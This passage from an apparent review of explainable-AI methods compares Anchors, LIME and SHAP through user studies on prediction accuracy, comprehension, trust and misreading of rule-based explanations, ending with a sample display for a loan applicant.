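| Re-arrest, two explanations | – / 72.9 / 95.8 | – / 63.1 / 45.4 | – / 24.4 / 19.2 |

After one explanation, students' precision was between 93.0% and 100% with anchors and between 57.5% and 98.1% with LIME. Students were also faster with anchors on every task. After two explanations on the census data, LIME was ahead by 2.5 points, but the samples were small. If the students split evenly, about 13 used each method on each dataset, and the gap amounts to about two predictions.

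Students with anchors answered far fewer questions, so precision alone overstates how well anchors worked. Multiplying precision by the percentage of questions answered gives the approximate number of correct predictions per 100 questions, and the remaining answers are wrong predictions.

| Task | LIME: right | LIME: wrong | Anchors: right | Anchors: wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census, one explanation | 61 | 28 | 43 | 0 |
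| Re-arrest, one explanation | 54 | 1 | 24 | 1 |
| First photograph | 41 | 30 | 30 | 2 |
| Second photograph | 41 | 13 | 27 | 0 |
| Census, two explanations | 71 | 8 | 54 | 8 |
| Re-arrest, two explanations | 46 | 17 | 43 | 2 |

LIME users made more correct predictions on all six tasks, but anchor users generally made fewer mistakes. Which method is better depends on how much harm a mistake does. On the first photograph, anchors are better if a wrong prediction does at least half as much harm as a right one does good. On the re-arrest data, after one explanation, LIME users made more than twice as many correct predictions as anchor users with hardly any more errors, so LIME is better there unless errors are extremely harmful.

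The students may also have used anchors for cases the rules didn't cover. They answered 43% of the census questions after seeing one anchor, although a single anchor covered only 8% to 11% of census records on average in the test with simulated users. The study may instead have used unusually broad rules, or the students may have relied on the ten predictions they had seen at the start.

The second census anchor gives another hint of this. With it, the students answered 62% of the questions, up from 43%, but their precision fell from 100% to 87.4%. If they still got the first 43% right, only about 59% of their extra predictions were correct, little better than the 54.8% they got right without any explanation. The 59% is only a rough estimate because the questions changed between rounds.

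In a poll afterwards, 21 of the 26 students preferred anchors, and 24 thought they would be more precise with them. The other two thought they would be more precise with LIME, but their results were better with anchors. Many said that applying a rule was easier than combining weights, especially with more than one explanation. This supports the claim that avoiding arithmetic helps, at least for students who understand what a weight is.

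### Preference and prediction

In later studies, people often preferred explanations that didn't help them. *An Evaluation of Explanation Methods for Black-Box Detectors of Machine-Generated Text* (2024) compared SHAP, LIME and Anchors on programs that judge whether a computer wrote a text. Participants predicted the detector's output before and after seeing explanations. SHAP improved their accuracy the most, followed by Anchors, but neither improvement was statistically significant. With LIME, accuracy fell by 13%, a statistically significant change. Yet participants rated LIME the most useful and Anchors the least.

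In *A Study Comparing Explainability Methods*, Matejová, Gojdičová and Paralič (2025) asked 25 computer science students and five doctors to rate explanations of a neural network that predicts diabetes. The comparison, from the Technical University of Košice in Slovakia, also included partial dependence plots (PDP), which show how the average prediction changes with one feature. Each cell shows the students' average score, then the doctors', on a scale from 1 to 5.

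| Rating | LIME | SHAP | Anchors | PDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understandable | 4.20 / 4.0 | 3.76 / 3.8 | 3.76 / 3.4 | 3.68 / 3.2 |
| Useful | 3.88 / 2.8 | 3.60 / 2.8 | 3.60 / 2.6 | 3.76 / 3.0 |
| Increases trust | 3.96 / 3.8 | 4.04 / 3.8 | 3.72 / 3.0 | 3.64 / 4.0 |
| Satisfying | 4.00 / 3.0 | 3.68 / 2.8 | 3.44 / 2.6 | 3.84 / 2.8 |

Both groups were least satisfied with Anchors, and the doctors also rated it lowest for usefulness and trust. But there were only five doctors, so if one of them gave a score two points lower, the average would fall by 0.4. The students' average satisfaction scores for LIME and Anchors differ by 0.56, about twice the standard error of that difference, which is weak evidence given how many ratings the table compares. A fifth rating, for informativeness, is hard to interpret because Matejová and colleagues treat lower scores as better.

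These results seem to contradict the 2018 poll, but the students in that poll had used both methods to predict a model's output before they voted, while the Košice participants only read and rated the explanations. A bar chart may look more informative on first reading, and a rule's advantage may appear only when someone has to apply it.

The Košice questionnaire had no ratings for fidelity or stability. Its participants would have had little basis for rating either, because they would have needed to see the model's predictions on other cases to judge fidelity and a rerun of the explanation method to judge stability.

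In *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025), a study that used loan applications, 12 participants called rule-based explanations useful and easy to understand. Eleven made similar comments about example-based explanations, and eight called feature-based explanations helpful. These counts of comments don't show which kind of explanation led to better decisions.

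Van der Waa, Nieuwburg and colleagues (2021) measured participants' decisions in *Evaluating XAI*. Healthy participants were asked to imagine that they had type 1 diabetes, and a computer advised them on how much insulin to take. One group saw rules, such as a lower dose when the temperature is below 10 degrees and a normal dose when it is above 30. Another group saw similar past situations, and a control group saw no explanation.

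The rules slightly improved people's understanding of the system. They helped participants identify the factor that decided the advice, but did not help them predict the advice in new situations. Neither kind of explanation led to better decisions about the dose. Van der Waa and colleagues suggest that this is because both describe a single decision and leave out the system's underlying reasoning. Their rules also described both sides of the decision boundary, which an anchor does not.

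Other research found that rules can help people predict a system's output when the rules cover the whole system. In an experiment described in *Features of Explainability* (2022), people received decision sets, which are collections of IF-THEN rules that describe a system. They predicted its output quickly and accurately and found the task easy. They were slower and less accurate at working out how a different input would change the output, and they found that task harder. A single anchor covers much less than a decision set, so its user should find it even harder to work out the effect of a different input.

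### Comprehension and trust

In *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?*, Kaufman, Endres and colleagues (2025) tested six ways of displaying explanations on 438 people, most of whom knew little or nothing about machine learning. Each person saw seven loan scenarios with one type of display. The model used age, education, occupation, working hours and sex. It was heavily biased, approving 24% of men and 1.4% of women in the test data. The displays included ELI5, which lists feature weights in a colored table, and Ceteris-Paribus profiles, which show how the prediction changes when one feature changes.

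| Display | Comprehension | Perceived bias | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 41.2 | 14.2 | 50.2 |
| SHAP waterfall plot | 39.7 | 12.6 | 52.0 |
| SHAP force plot | 38.7 | 15.0 | 45.8 |
| ELI5 | 36.3 | 13.9 | 51.4 |
| Ceteris-Paribus profiles | 23.9 | 10.5 | 58.3 |
| Anchors | 23.0 | 11.9 | 53.9 |

Anchors had the lowest comprehension score and the second-highest trust. The low comprehension is partly due to the questions. Participants had to say whether the model would approve the person shown, which feature had the most predictive power, and which features pushed the model toward "yes" or "no". The last two require information that LIME and SHAP display directly and that a rule doesn't contain. No question required participants to predict the model's output for someone else, which is what anchors are designed for.

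The trust score isn't evidence for anchors either, because this model didn't deserve much trust. Across all participants, those who understood the model better trusted it less (correlation −0.28). Kaufman and colleagues found that perceived bias accounted for most of this link. Each extra point of comprehension was associated with 0.27 more points of perceived bias, and each point of perceived bias with 2.35 fewer points of trust. The product of the two is an indirect effect of about −0.63. The remaining direct effect was close to zero.

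They then tested the link with experiments. Adding explicit values to the Ceteris-Paribus display raised comprehension by 0.68 standard deviations and lowered trust by 0.26. Using a fairer model raised trust by 0.44 standard deviations. In another experiment, they changed only the display, so that the model's bias was harder to notice, and trust still rose by 0.20 standard deviations. A bank could therefore gain its customers' trust by choosing an explanation that hides unfair treatment.

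A faithful anchor can still hide bias. On the same test data, the rule "female" predicts refusal with a precision of 98.6%, so it would pass a threshold of 0.95. The rule "under 37" falls just short, with a precision of 94.6%. A small sampling error could therefore let the age rule pass, and it covers more people, since 37 is the median age and women make up only about a third of this dataset. A refused woman of 30 might learn from one run that her age was enough for a refusal, and from another that her sex was. Rules based on other features could also pass, and then neither explanation would include her sex.

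Anchors did better in an online experiment that tested a narrower kind of comprehension. Participants saw a prediction about obesity or re-offending with an anchor, a LIME explanation or a counterfactual, which describes a change to the input that would change the prediction. They then picked the features they thought the model had used. Anchors conveyed the most important features best, while people shown counterfactuals did no better than a control group without explanations. But the researchers scored the answers against the features in the explanation, so a high score shows that someone read the rule correctly, which is much easier than understanding the model.

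In the same experiment, the use of graphics or text affected trust more than comprehension, and people trusted graphics more. *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format on User Comprehension* (Rago, Palfi and colleagues, 2024) found that people preferred text in explanations of a cancer-risk tool, and that format often mattered more than content. Studies that compare Anchors as text with SHAP as a chart therefore can't separate the effect of the rule from that of its presentation.

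*Explainable Activity Recognition for Smart Home Systems* (2021) describes a system that used household sensors to infer what a resident was doing. Explanations from both SHAP and Anchors made people more confident in the system, and SHAP's had the larger effect. However, confusing explanations led some participants to doubt the system when it was right. SHAP may have done better because 83.2% of its explanations referred to events that had happened rather than events that hadn't, compared with 65.5% for Anchors. For example, "the stove was on" is a more natural reason for "cooking" than "nobody opened the front door".

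In a study by Van der Waa and colleagues, participants who saw rules tended to follow the advice even when it was wrong. The researchers had expected that rules would not be very persuasive, because they are factual and give no evidence that the advice is right. The finding matters for anchors because wrong predictions can have precise rules too.

### How people misread a rule

**People can mistake a sufficient condition for a necessary one.** If a parent tells a child, "If you finish your homework, you can watch TV", the child will assume that there is no TV without homework. Linguists call this inference conditional perfection, and it is usually reasonable in conversation. But someone who reads "income high AND debt low" this way will wrongly predict that the model will reject the applicant with high income, high debt and a home.

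**Taking a condition as a cause.** Suppose the model approves the applicant with all three features, and she later takes on a large debt. Someone who thinks low debt caused the approval will expect a refusal, but the model still approves her because she owns a home. The precision test can't reveal this because it never changes the conditions in the rule.

A refused applicant could mistake an anchor for advice on how to get approved. For someone with low income, high debt and no home, the anchor is "income low". She might take a second job to raise her income and apply again, and the model could still refuse her because she still has high debt and no home. An anchor gives conditions that keep a decision the same, but she needs to know which changes would reverse it.

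Some readers may even infer a cause in the real world, for example that low debt makes people repay their loans, but the rule describes only the model.

**Readers may take the rule as the model's only reason.** The approved applicant satisfies both the debt rule and "income high AND owner". If she sees only the debt rule, she may think owning a house didn't count. An auditor can make the same mistake with a protected feature, by assuming that the model doesn't use "sex" because the rule doesn't include it.

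A reader may apply the rule beyond its scope, for example to someone who meets only most of its conditions or to another lender's model. This should be less common with anchors than with LIME, because an anchor shows its scope. The 2018 results are consistent with that, since students with anchors chose "I don't know" more often.

In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, Xuan, Small and colleagues studied what people infer when an explanation leaves information out. They recruited 200 people in the United Kingdom, 79% of whom had no or negligible knowledge of machine learning. Participants saw explanations of a model that predicts the risk of disease and judged statements as true, false or impossible to infer. Each explanation came with one statement about information it contained and one about information it left out. The right answer to the second was always "cannot infer".

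The study covered four types of explanation: overall feature importance, a plot of how two features affect the prediction, counterfactuals, and the model's own structure. On questions about information the explanation contained, accuracy was 85% for the plot, 68% for feature importance, 53% for counterfactuals and 50% for the model's structure. On questions about missing information, accuracy was significantly higher for counterfactuals than for the other three types, but only 39% of participants recognized that they couldn't infer the answer, compared with the 33% expected from guessing among the three options.

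The explanations that people understood best were also the ones they most often over-interpreted. Participants who wrongly thought they could infer the missing information were more confident than those who recognized that they couldn't. Participants' scores on questions about what the explanations contained didn't predict their scores on questions about what the explanations left out, so a bank can't check for misreadings by asking customers whether they understood.

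Xuan and colleagues didn't test IF-THEN rules. Of the four types of explanation they tested, counterfactuals are the most similar, because both are short texts that name a few features. The counterfactuals didn't show how important the named features were, yet most participants thought they could judge a statement about it. People probably make the same mistake with anchors, perhaps more often, since rules are easier to read.

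### When a rerun gives a different rule

If an applicant asks for her explanation again, she might receive "income high AND owner" instead of the debt rule. She could conclude that the decision had changed or that the bank was inventing reasons. The evidence about such reactions is indirect.

In *Minimalistic Explanations* (2019), people looked at image anchors and made their own by circling the parts of a picture that mattered. Their choices differed considerably from each other's and from the model's. Participants said they didn't expect explanations to overlap, but did expect them to match their intuition. By that standard, both rules for the loan applicant might be acceptable, since low debt and owning a home are each sensible reasons to lend. People might be more concerned if the rule switched to an odd condition, even if the new rule were equally precise.

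However, people who tolerate differences between two explainers may still object when one system gives two explanations for the same decision. *Predictability and Comprehensibility in Post-Hoc XAI Methods* (2023) recommends that explanations be consistent, based on a user study of LIME and SHAP. The smart-home result also suggests that a second rule might confuse an applicant and lead them to doubt a correct decision.

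Most applicants will see the rule from only one run and have no reason to suspect that another exists. If rules persuade people as they did in the insulin experiment, applicants will probably accept whichever one they get. Researchers could test this directly by giving one group two different rules for the same decision and another group the same two rules with a note that both are valid. They could then compare how much each group trusts the model and how well each group predicts the model's other decisions.

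### A display for the loan applicant

Software developers will often have to write such explanations, and they tend to write them for people like themselves. In two experiments, 194 developers without special training wrote explanations for a tool that screens for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease. They often ignored written guidance. Stricter enforcement improved formal compliance, but most of the explanations were still unsuitable for doctors and patients. Common problems included technical errors, medical jargon and a focus on what developers care about.

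The display below is for the toy applicant with high income, low debt and a home. It avoids the terms "precision", "coverage" and "anchor", and each part addresses one of the misreadings above.

| Part of the display | Text for the applicant |
|---|---|
| Decision | The computer model approved your application. |
| Rule | You have a high income and low debt. For this model, those two facts are enough for approval. |
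| Precision | We checked every possible combination of income, debt and home ownership. The model approves everyone who has a high income and low debt. |
| Coverage | This rule applies to 2 of the 8 possible kinds of applicant. You can't use it to predict the decision for anyone else. |
| Alternative rule | You also have a high income and own a home. Those two facts are enough for approval too. |
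| What this doesn't mean | People with high debt aren't always refused. Low debt isn't enough without a high income. The rule describes how the model decides, not whether you will repay the loan. |
| If you ask again | You may see the two rules in a different order. That doesn't mean the decision has changed. |

The precision line can use the word "everyone" because the toy model has only eight cases. For a real anchor with an estimated precision of 0.96, the bank could write: "We tested the model on made-up applications with a high income and low debt. It approved about 96 out of 100 and refused about 4." Calling the applications made-up makes clear that they didn't come from real customers. The wording also avoids "96% accurate", which an applicant could read as a 96% chance that the decision was right.

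The coverage line needs a similar change. The bank could write "about 1 in 4 of last year's applicants had both a high income and low debt", provided it had counted real applicants rather than perturbed samples.

If a real model has many anchors for one person, the display could show two or three and state that others exist.

A bank should test the display by asking applicants to use it. It could ask one group whether the model would approve someone with a high income, high debt and a home. The answer is yes, because the alternative rule applies. The bank could then remove that rule from the display and ask a second group the same question. The right answer is now "I can't tell", and anyone who answers "no" has mistaken a sufficient condition for a necessary one.
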